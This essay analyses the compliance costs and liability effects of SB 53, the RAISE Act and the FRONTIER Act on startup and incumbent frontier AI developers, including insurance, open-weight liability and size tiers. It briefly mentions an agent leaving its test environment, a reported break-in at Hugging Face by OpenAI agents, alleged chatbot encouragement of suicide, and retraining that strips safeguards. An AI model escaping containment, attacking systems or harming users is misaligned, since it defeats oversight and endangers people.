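California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act all apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each puts a few duties on every such developer and adds heavier ones for large developers.

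Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. This could fit on one page, and the developer can put it in a document it would publish anyway. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same seven items.

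A large developer must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its model reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

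| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not enacted |
| **Every frontier developer** | | | |
| Model report | By release | By release | By release |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| **Large developers only** | | | |
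| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly | Usually quarterly |
| Registration and fees | No | Every two years | Every year |

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. It counts stolen weights or loss of control over a model even if no death or injury results, which the state laws require. If an employee copied a model's weights to a personal laptop without permission, the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a startup might have to decide over a weekend whether an agent that briefly left its test environment counts.

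### Estimates from language models

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Rinehart (2025) tried using language models to estimate compliance costs. He started with California privacy rules, one of which makes businesses assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. Economists working for the state consulted people in the industry and estimated that this would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or about $6,800 at the average wage they used, $56.40 an hour.

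Rinehart then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the same work. For the first year, Claude's and Grok's estimates were between 400 and 580 hours, or about $23,000 to $33,000 at the same wage, while ChatGPT's was 90 to 250 hours. For each later year, the official estimate was 18 to 36 hours, ChatGPT's was 40 to 150, and the other two models' was 150 to 240. Rinehart concluded that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden.

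That conclusion is hard to support from this exercise. A language model playing a compliance officer has no experience of compliance, and it may simply repeat what lobbyists and compliance vendors have written. Nobody checked the estimates against companies' recorded hours. The highest estimate was more than six times the lowest, and Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic". Official estimates can also be far too low or far too high. He cites a Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

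The privacy rules also cover as many as 52,000 ordinary businesses, so we couldn't learn much about frontier developers even from an accurate figure for those rules. For the one AI reporting rule in the exercise, a 2024 Commerce Department proposal, two of the three models came fairly close to the official figure of 333 hours per company.

A few months later, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applied a similar method to a draft of the RAISE Act. The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. That draft included regular outside audits, which the final law doesn't require, so the figures are probably too high for the current paperwork.

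### A rough cost for frontier developers

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53, although it has applied since January 2026. California's first official reports under the law, due by or soon after 1 January 2027, will cover incidents, employees' reports and whether the legal definitions need updating, but they don't have to include what developers spent. The state could ask developers for that figure, since the law covers so few of them.

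Until then, we can only make a rough estimate. Suppose a small frontier developer spends 80 hours reading the laws and getting advice, 80 hours setting up a system to spot and report incidents, and 20 hours on each of two model reports. At $148 an hour, the rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, those 200 hours would cost about $30,000. At $1,000 an hour, which a leading law firm might charge, they would cost $200,000. The smallest developer likely to cross 10^26 operations spends about $70 million on its training run, so even the higher figure would equal only about 0.3% of that.

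For a large developer, the 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the RAISE estimate would cost about $160,000 to $420,000 at the consultants' rate and $1.1 million to $2.8 million at the law firm's. A developer that had just become large under the FRONTIER Act would be spending an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. The highest estimate, $2.8 million, is about 0.8% of that annual spending.

These sums exclude the safety work that a framework describes. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires particular tests, so it is unclear how much testing is enough. If a regulator expected a thorough programme, a newcomer might have to pay something like the $6 million a year in the earlier testing example, and the cost of writing it up would be small by comparison.

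The major developers already bear much of the cost of disclosure, since they were publishing frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. A newcomer that reaches the size threshold may have to start from scratch. This is a barrier to entry in the strict sense, though probably a low one.

### Trade secrets

All three measures let a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy.

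A small developer would have little to redact under the state laws, because a rival could learn most of the seven items by visiting the company's website and trying the model. The federal report would add any risk assessments the developer had carried out under its safety framework, but a small developer isn't required to have a framework.

Large developers have more to lose from disclosure than small ones. A risk assessment could reveal how a company gets dangerous answers out of its own model, and a summary of internal risks could reveal that it has an unreleased model well ahead of its public one. California and New York exempt incident reports and those summaries from public records requests, but a leak or a hack could still expose them.

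It isn't clear whether the risk of revealing trade secrets hurts incumbents or newcomers more. Incumbents have more secrets, but also more lawyers to protect them. A challenger that has only just become large may depend on a single training method, so accidentally revealing it in a disclosure could hurt the company more than all the paperwork.

### Promises a developer has to keep

The law firm Davis Polk notes in *California governor signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* that SB 53 adds to large developers' legal risk by requiring them to follow the practices they publish. If a company promises ten tests before each release and runs nine, it has broken the law, even if the missing test would have found nothing. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

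Both state laws require small frontier developers to file reports, but the laws' main penalties apply only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would apply to any frontier developer that broke the reporting rules. Under the Act, a startup with $50 million in yearly revenue could in theory owe a fifth of that revenue for filing an incident report ten days late.

The bill penalises a false statement in a model report only if the developer made it knowingly, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

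### Different rules in different states

New York's law originally differed a good deal from California's. An amendment that became law in March 2026 aligned the two laws, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe in *The new frontier*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The remaining differences seem manageable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states. A developer could write one framework for California and New York and report every incident within 72 hours, which would also meet California's 15-day deadline. It would still have to file with two agencies, follow California's whistleblower rules and, if large, register in New York. Illinois adds outside audits for the largest developers, a much bigger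 difference than any of these.

Both states can also let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Congress could therefore remove some of the duplication without overriding either law.

Some incumbents would prefer that federal law override the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's June blueprint that would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and preempt the states. This is decent evidence that at least one incumbent finds the duties themselves tolerable.

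A single national rule wouldn't necessarily help a challenger, however. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years wouldn't count as large in California or New York, where the revenue threshold is $500 million, but it would under the FRONTIER Act. The federal bill would save Google some duplicate filings, but it would require this company to have a framework, a registration and a yearly audit that it doesn't need today.

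### When releasing weights requires a new report

The July bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that launches a model on its own servers and publishes the weights later would probably need two reports. A developer that publishes the weights at launch needs only one. This is slightly awkward, because the gradual approach is safer.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether every release of weights counts as a substantial modification, which the text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines as a change that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". On one reading, a release counts only if it creates a need for a new risk assessment, so publishing the weights of an outdated model might not count. On the other, every release counts, because Congress listed the release of weights as an example in the belief that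 it always creates that need. The Under Secretary's criteria for modified models could settle the question. SB 53 and RAISE don't list the release of weights as an example. They require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

The assessment for the second report would be the main expense if the Under Secretary expected a small developer to find out what its model could do after hostile retraining. A nonprofit that gives its models away might then decide to keep the old model on its servers.

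The state laws look safer for a startup that adapts somebody else's weights. They define a frontier developer partly by how much computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so spending $10,000 to adapt a model shouldn't make the startup a frontier developer. The federal definition is less clear on this point.

An open-weight developer usually can't see what people do with its model, and the deadline for reporting an incident doesn't start until the developer learns of it. But if a newspaper reported that criminals had used a modified copy in a deadly attack, the developer would have 24 or 72 hours to decide whether the copy still counted as its model and whether the model had contributed materially to the harm.

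### What newcomers and researchers gain

Disclosure can also lower the cost of entry. A startup can read the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to see which dangers they test for, when they add safeguards and who has to approve a release. If this cut a quarter of the 2,810 hours in the highest RAISE estimate, the startup would save about $100,000 at the consultants' rate. It still wouldn't get the test questions, which cost much more to develop.

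California's legislature declared in SB 53 that greater transparency can advance competition, but gave no figures. The law accounts for only part of the benefit of published frameworks, because the leading developers published theirs before they had to. It adds a requirement that every large developer cover the same topics, and it prevents any of them from quietly ceasing to publish.

Academic researchers may gain more, since they can't train frontier models themselves. Risk summaries let them compare how companies test for the same danger. The FRONTIER Act would require the summaries to be machine-readable, which would make comparing dozens of models much easier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats producing evidence for future policy as the law's main purpose.

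The data on incidents will be thinner. California will publish its first yearly summary after 1 January 2027, and New York will follow a year later, but both states will combine the incidents and remove the companies' names. With perhaps ten developers reporting, a summary detailed enough to be useful might identify them, so the states may publish very little.

Disclosure also places almost no burden on universities. New York exempts colleges in the state when they do academic research on AI. California has no such exemption, but hardly any university trains a model with 10^26 operations.

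### Could disclosure become expensive?

Disclosure probably has the lowest entry cost of the four options. In the earlier examples, a licence cost the startup $200 million in lost value and a testing mandate cost it $6 million a year, while a small developer's disclosures cost $30,000 to $200,000. At the consultants' rate, paperwork would have to take about 40,000 hours a year, or 20 full-time staff, to cost as much as the testing. Liability requires no paperwork, but investors have to allow for a claim that could bankrupt a young company.

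This ranking could most easily change if a regulator asked for much more detail. Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which companies they should cover. If the Under Secretary's minimum contents for frameworks under the FRONTIER Act included specific tests, large developers would in effect be required to run them. And if officials had to accept a report before the developer could release its model, even a one-page report could cause a long delay.

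Wider coverage could also make disclosure expensive. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, objected in its *RAISE Act Campaign* that a clause in an earlier version of New York's law, since dropped, would have covered anyone who spent more than $5 million on computing to distil a frontier model. By Rinehart's estimates for a similar draft, at the consultants' rate, compliance would have added 3% to 8% to the cost of such a project.

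## Does liability favour small developers or large ones?

Liability can cost a small developer less than a large one, because no company can pay more than it owns. If a startup with $100 million in assets causes $10 billion of harm, it pays $100 million and closes. The victims, or taxpayers who help them, bear the other $9.9 billion. Lawyers call a company that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof".

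### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Shavell (1986) worked out how this changes a company's behaviour. A company with $30,000 treats a possible claim for $100,000 the same as a claim for $30,000. It may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good, and spend too little on making it safe.

Call the yearly chance of an accident p, the harm H and the company's assets A. Then:

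expected payment = p × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a startup and an incumbent each have a model with a 0.1% chance per year of causing $10 billion in harm, so the expected harm from each is $10 million a year. If the incumbent can pay in full, it expects to pay $10 million a year. The startup has $100 million in assets and can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay $100,000 a year, or 1% of the harm it expects to cause.

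For the startup earning $50 million a year in the earlier examples, an expected cost of $100,000 a year is 0.2% of revenue. The incumbent's $10 million is 0.05% of its $20 billion. The startup's share is slightly larger, but it would be 20% without the limit on what the startup can pay. An expected cost of $100,000 a year is very unlikely to stop anyone from entering the market.

Liability is unlikely to make a startup careful if the startup can pay for only a small share of the harm it might cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of an accident, which reduces expected harm by $5 million. An incumbent that can pay for all of the harm would expect to pay $5 million less, so it buys the safeguard. A startup that can pay for only 1% of the harm would expect to pay only $50,000 less, so it has no financial reason to buy it.

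The problem is milder if developers are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law expects. Suppose the safeguard cost $80,000 instead, and courts expected developers to use it. Under strict liability the startup still wouldn't buy it, because it would save only $50,000. Under negligence, buying it would remove the startup's liability entirely and save $100,000. But even under negligence, the startup wouldn't buy the $2 million version.

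The damages from a large enough disaster would exceed an incumbent's assets too. Anthropic, valued at $1.3 trillion, could cover $10 billion in damages many times over, but not a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. Liability would then give every developer too little reason to be careful, although Anthropic would still have far more to lose than a startup.

### Have small firms moved into dangerous industries?

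If small firms escape most of their liability, stricter liability should draw them into dangerous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tested this with a regression analysis of small-firm entry across the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which may cause disease decades after exposure, when the company responsible may no longer exist. Liability rules for such harms changed in the early 1970s, and Ringleb and Wiggins linked this to a substantial shift in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They argued that large companies were spinning off dangerous work to protect their assets from future claims.

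*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes a well-known example involving the pesticide Kepone. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The Environmental Protection Agency later fined Life Sciences $3.8 million for contamination, but the company was then worth $32 and never paid.

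The 1990 study is weaker evidence about competition than it first appears. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study doesn't report how many of the new small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. A subsidiary that exists to shield its parent from liability adds no competition. The federal government also began regulating pollution and workplace safety much more heavily around 1970, so liability wasn't the only change these industries faced.

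Later studies have found a less consistent pattern. Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 across states with different liability laws, and their results fit the idea that strict liability moves risky work to smaller firms. But a later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, argues that hiring a nearly insolvent contractor can backfire, because the contractor takes less care and so creates more liability for the company that hired it. Brooks found that oil companies contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* spill increased their liability. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, found that companies whose workers had been exposed to newly identified carcinogens tended to respond by growing through acquisitions, especially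 if they were financially weak.

The most recent evidence supports the original idea again, at least for oil and gas wells. Owners must seal a well at the end of its life, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, which found that low-value wells tended to pass to smaller companies. Five years after a transfer, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than wells that had stayed with the same owner, and small firms were especially unlikely to seal theirs. Not all the transfers were attempts to avoid the bill. Some made economic sense because small firms can keep a poor well running cheaply.

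A well has a predictable cost at the end of its life, whereas an AI catastrophe would be rare and enormous. Liability therefore gives an AI company much less reason to stay small. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of a small taxi company that often injures people. Each cab it adds is another asset that victims of its other cabs can claim, so it has a good reason not to grow. In the AI example, another $100 million in assets would raise the startup's expected payment by only $100,000 a year, which wouldn't discourage it from growing.

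An incumbent could try to get the same protection by releasing its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets. But the subsidiary would probably need its parent's computers, staff and brand, which would give victims a good argument for suing the parent too. A startup that has spent $70 million renting chips for a training run doesn't need a subsidiary, because it no longer has that money to pay victims.

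### Ordinary lawsuits cost small firms more

Most claims are much smaller than $10 billion, and a small company has to pay those in full. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tort Costs for Small Businesses* (2023) reports that American businesses with revenue of $10 million or less earned 20% of commercial revenue in 2021 but bore 48% of the commercial costs of torts, the wrongs for which courts award compensation. They paid about 3.7 times as much per dollar of revenue as larger businesses. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the Chamber lobbies for limits on lawsuits and these businesses are very different from AI developers. But it is plausible that small companies pay proportionally more, since even a claim with no merit requires a lawyer.

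Legal defence is largely a fixed cost. The chemical company DuPont spent over $40 million in ten years defending itself against lawsuits over jaw implants, and won every one that went to trial. At $4 million a year, a similar defence would take 8% of the startup's revenue and 0.02% of the incumbent's.

Investors may worry more about a pending lawsuit than about a possible catastrophe. People who invest in startups expect many of them to fail anyway, so a 0.1% chance of losing everything in a catastrophe hardly matters. But suppose a startup has $100 million in assets and faces a $300 million claim with a 50% chance of success. Anyone who invests another $50 million has an even chance of losing it to the claimant. The startup may be unable to raise money until the case ends, which could take years.

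Under liability, a small developer pays only part of the damages when the harm far exceeds its assets, but pays in full when the harm is small enough for it to afford. The judgment-proof problem therefore does little to reduce the liability of a startup whose chatbot gives bad financial advice.

### Whom plaintiffs sue

A plaintiff gains little by winning against a company that can't pay, so lawyers prefer defendants with money. The 2026 cases against OpenAI fit this pattern. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted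 or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

In November, California also sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

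These cases are imperfect evidence that plaintiffs choose rich defendants. OpenAI has far more users than any startup, so it would probably draw more complaints even if lawyers ignored money. Attorneys general may also care more about changing a company's conduct than about collecting compensation. And small companies are sometimes sued. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot startup Character.AI over the death of her son, though she also named Google as a defendant.

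Letting victims sue a startup's richer partner as well as the startup gives them a better chance of compensation. It can also make rich companies reluctant to work with startups.

### Medical implants and the suppliers who left

Vitek, the leading American producer of jaw implants in the 1980s, used about five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer in each implant. When the implants began to break up inside patients, Vitek faced many lawsuits and went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the product, according to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019).

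DuPont then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also withdrew, after similar litigation over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of those that stayed demanded proof that a customer had enough insurance and other assets to cover the supplier's legal costs.

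Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so the comparison would capture the loss of suppliers and not the failure of those products. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990. It also fell among American companies relative to foreign ones, which could buy polymers from suppliers abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation.

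The fall in implant patenting affected companies of all sizes, so liability didn't simply favour large implant makers over small ones. The polymer suppliers' own patenting did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business. Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

Liability doesn't usually do this much damage. Galasso and Luo cite two large earlier studies that linked greater liability to more research or patenting on average, partly because liability rewards companies for inventing safer products. In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they found that lawsuits led companies to launch fewer new devices of the type involved, but did not slow their patenting and seemed to make devices safer.

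The implant case was unusual because the suppliers had almost nothing to gain by staying. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers could also withdraw from AI, where harms are hard to predict and many of the innovators are startups that might go bankrupt. This seems unlikely for cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which earn a great deal from renting computers to AI developers. They would probably demand insurance or a promise to cover their legal costs before they gave up the business, and a startup would find those terms harder to meet than an incumbent would. A company that publishes weights for free is much more like DuPont, because it doesn't charge the developers who use them.

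### Compulsory insurance

A government could make sure victims get paid by requiring every developer to insure against the full $10 billion. If the insurer charged exactly the expected harm, each developer would pay $10 million a year. In practice it would charge more, to cover its own costs and because nobody knows whether the true chance is 0.1%. The last two rows of the table use a premium of twice the expected harm.

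| | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without insurance | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| Premium equal to expected harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share of revenue | 20% | 0.05% |
| Premium at twice expected harm | $20 million | $20 million |
| Share of revenue | 40% | 0.1% |

At the lower premium, the incumbent's expected cost stays the same because the premium replaces the damages it expected to pay, while the startup's cost rises a hundredfold. The insurance requirement turns an advantage for small developers into a barrier to entry that costs more than the $6 million a year in the testing example. If the law let rich companies prove they could pay damages instead of buying insurance, the incumbent could also avoid the insurer's mark-up.

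Whether this barrier is bad depends on what the startup would have contributed. If its model brings society less than $10 million a year in benefits, after its other costs, the premium rightly keeps it off the market. A government could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell objected that this excludes companies indiscriminately. For example, a rule that only companies with $10 billion may train frontier models would exclude a startup that could easily afford the expected harm. But if the premium is twice the expected harm, insurance can also exclude developers worth having. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both requirements can wrongly keep out companies with few assets.

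In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage that exceeded their own assets, and insurers set premiums partly by a driller's safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Small drillers then broke water protection rules noticeably less often, while large drillers' behaviour barely changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst records left the industry. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The mandate therefore left fewer small competitors but was probably still worthwhile.

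Insurers in Texas could judge drillers by their past violations. An AI insurer would have no record of billion-dollar accidents and might refuse cover at any price. The mandate would then in effect ban every developer that couldn't self-insure. Insurers would also need to see how careful each developer was. Shavell showed that if they can't, full insurance may make a company less careful, because it no longer has even its own assets at risk. The outside audits in the FRONTIER Act could give insurers some of the information they need.

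A lower insurance requirement would reduce the barrier. If the premium equalled the expected harm, $1 billion of cover would cost the startup $1 million a year, or 2% of revenue, but victims of a $10 billion accident might not be compensated for most of their losses. Developers could share the remaining losses, as American nuclear plant operators do up to a limit. Incumbents would then have a reason to monitor startups' safety, and perhaps to lobby to keep them out of the market.

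Another approach is to make a company's owners pay what the company can't. LoPucki argues in *Against Limited Liability* that protecting owners puts properly insured companies at a disadvantage. A 2026 piece of the same title, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out a version in which only owners who control a company would be liable, so ordinary shareholders could still spread their money across many companies. At an AI startup, this would mostly threaten the founders, since a venture fund with a tenth of the shares seldom controls the company. Founders rarely have billions of dollars, so victims of a catastrophe would gain little, but the risk of liability could discourage people from starting a company.

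### Open weights that someone else has modified

Suppose a small company publishes a model's weights, a stranger trains away the safeguards, and a criminal uses the modified model in an attack. The stranger may be anonymous and the criminal may have no money, so the victims would probably sue the company that published the original.

American law gives suppliers of parts and materials some protection in comparable cases. Galasso and Luo explain that a supplier generally isn't liable unless the part itself was defective or the way it was built into the product caused the harm. A buyer who substantially alters the material usually takes on the responsibility. A developer that publishes a model's weights could argue that it supplied a sound component and somebody else made it dangerous.

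Victims could reasonably reply that everyone in the field knows users can remove an open model's safeguards, so the publisher could have foreseen that someone would. They could also point out that DuPont's polymer was harmless in most of its uses, whereas a model that can help to make a pathogen has that dangerous ability before anyone modifies it. If liability requires negligence, a court might ask whether the developer tested the effects of hostile retraining before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A small developer that couldn't afford such a test would be in a weaker position. It is hard to predict how courts would rule, and DuPont's experience suggests that even a developer that wins could spend millions of dollars on its defence.

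The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over defective AI products. It would also treat a business that substantially modified someone else's system as a developer. That would make a startup that adapts published weights easier to sue, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the original publisher. The July FRONTIER Act leaves the question to existing law.

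Lawsuits could also lead large publishers such as Amazon and Meta to stop releasing model weights. Startups that build on those models would then be in the same position as the implant makers. Congress could exempt publishers, as it exempted polymer suppliers in 1998. But a publisher of weights can do more to prevent misuse than DuPont could, by testing the model and deciding not to release it. A full exemption would remove the financial reason to do either. An exemption only for publishers that had tested for the worst case would be safer, though large companies would qualify more easily.

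### Universities

A rich university faces the liability of a large company but can't recover the money from customers. If it has a $10 billion endowment that claimants can reach and releases a model with the same 0.1% risk, its expected liability is $10 million a year, a hundred times the startup's. Its trustees could easily decide that publishing weights isn't worth the risk.

Sovereign immunity, the rule that protects states from many lawsuits, often extends to state universities and may block a claim against them or limit the damages. A state university and a private one could therefore face very different liability for releasing the same model.

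A university is more likely to modify another developer's frontier model than to train its own. Studying how further training removes safeguards creates little liability if the university keeps the modified weights inside the laboratory. If it publishes them, it could become the richest defendant that people harmed by the model are able to sue.

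## Can exemptions and size tiers remove the disadvantage?

A government can spare small developers the cost of a rule by exempting them, or by sorting developers into size tiers, which set each developer's duties according to its revenue, spending or staff. The 2003 text of Circular A-4, included in OMB (2003), encourages federal agencies to consider this. It recognises that compliance may be more expensive for small firms, especially if it involves large fixed costs. An agency may therefore set different requirements for large and small firms, based on differences in expected costs or benefits.

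OMB also warned agencies against placing a heavier burden on part of an industry solely because that part can better afford it. OMB considers this inefficient because the most productive firms may end up with costs out of proportion to the harm they do. An agency that wants stricter duties for Google than for a startup therefore needs a reason beyond Google's greater ability to pay.

### When an exemption is worth having

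Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, makes the economic case for small-business exemptions from two observations. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms, and the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow with its size. Suppose a rule costs a firm F plus v for each dollar of its revenue R, and prevents b of harm for each dollar of revenue. If b is larger than v, the rule does more good than harm at that firm only when:

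R > F / (b − v)

Suppose compliance costs a company a fixed $5 million (F) plus 1% of its revenue (v), and prevents harm worth 3% of its revenue (b). The benefit then exceeds the cost only for companies with more than $250 million in revenue. A company earning $50 million would spend $5.5 million to prevent $1.5 million of harm, so exempting it makes sense. A company earning $20 billion would spend $205 million to prevent $600 million of harm.

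An exemption also gives a firm just below the threshold a reason to stay below it. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985), by the economists William Brock and David Evans, found that lighter rules for small firms can still be efficient, even though some firms will limit their growth to qualify.

Bradford's first observation applies well to frontier AI, but the second applies poorly. A model's potential harm depends mostly on its capabilities and who can access it, and the developer's revenue is only a rough guide to either.

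### Two labs under four sets of thresholds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, but they define large developers differently. Under the two state laws, a large developer is one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, it is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The thresholds for that act's very large tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

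Anthropic (2026) proposed a fourth set in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 operations, but only if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This is narrower than the proposal in Amodei's essay from the same month, which mentions only a compute threshold.

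Two hypothetical labs have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months, Lab A has spent $3 billion on AI, half of it in the last year, and earned $20 million. Lab B has spent $1.2 billion, spread evenly, and earned $60 million.

| | Test for the heavier duties | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Revenue | Not large | Not large |
| July FRONTIER Act | Revenue *and* spending | Not large | Large |
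| Anthropic's framework | Revenue *or* spending | Covered | Not covered |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lab B must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, while Lab A, which spends two and a half times as much as Lab B, stays in the lowest tier. Under Anthropic's framework, Lab A faces the heavier requirements instead. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, is a real example of a lab like A. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without having a product on sale.

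There is some reason to treat Lab A lightly, because a lab with almost no sales probably has few users, so fewer people can misuse its model. But it could still lose control of the model or have it stolen, and a lab that spends $3 billion can easily afford an audit. If the aim is to spare developers that can't pay, spending is a better test than revenue. Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act would go too far, though, because a company with $51 million in revenue from some other business would then count as large as soon as it trained one frontier model.

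In practice, the bill's revenue test will exempt few labs that have a product. A lab passes $50 million in 36 months if its revenue averages $1.4 million a month, which is about 70,000 people paying $20 a month. Most of the protection for startups comes from the $1 billion spending test.

Lab B's extra duties might cost it about $5 million a year, using the highest paperwork estimate and the average Sarbanes-Oxley figure from the earlier examples. That is a little over 1% of its annual AI spending. The tiers have moved the disadvantage from the smallest developers to a mid-sized one, much as Trebbi and his coauthors found among American firms generally. For disclosure and audits, though, the disadvantage is small.

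Adding up spending over 36 months could hurt a company in trouble. The Under Secretary would check the totals on the first day of each month, but a startup that spent $1.2 billion in one year and then cut back sharply could still be classed as large for most of the next three years.

The bill counts affiliates so that a rich company can't escape its duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the definition in the U.S. House text mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting slip, and it could let an incumbent claim relief meant for startups.

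OMB's warning matters most for the very large tier. Amazon easily meets both financial tests, so it would need a licensed verifier if Ergo took more than 10^26 operations, even though Ergo is well behind the best models. A startup with a more dangerous model and little revenue would need neither a verifier nor an auditor. An agency following Circular A-4 would have to show not just that the largest developers can pay, but that their models pose more risk, perhaps because far more people use them.

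### Adapting somebody else's frontier model

The July bill may treat a startup that adapts a published frontier model as a frontier developer, because it adds the computing for the original training run to any later fine-tuning. A startup that spends $10,000 adapting an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train could therefore count as one.

The argument against this broad reading is that the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" the required amount of computing power, and the startup used only a tiny fraction of that amount. The bill also lists training and fine-tuning separately when it defines AI spending, which suggests that fine-tuning a model isn't the same as training one. Finally, the bill counts computing power used for changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which could mean only the developer's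 own earlier model.

The narrower reading seems better, but a careful lawyer might not assure a client that it is correct. If the broader reading is right, the startup's reports could cost $30,000 to $200,000 by the earlier estimate, or 3 to 20 times what it spent on the model. Most small projects would stop or switch to a base model trained below the threshold. The size tiers wouldn't help, because these duties apply even in the lowest tier.

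Congress had a good reason to count the total computing used to train a model. If only a company's own computing counted, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and hand it to another for the same amount of further training. The finished model would be well over the threshold, but neither company would have crossed it.

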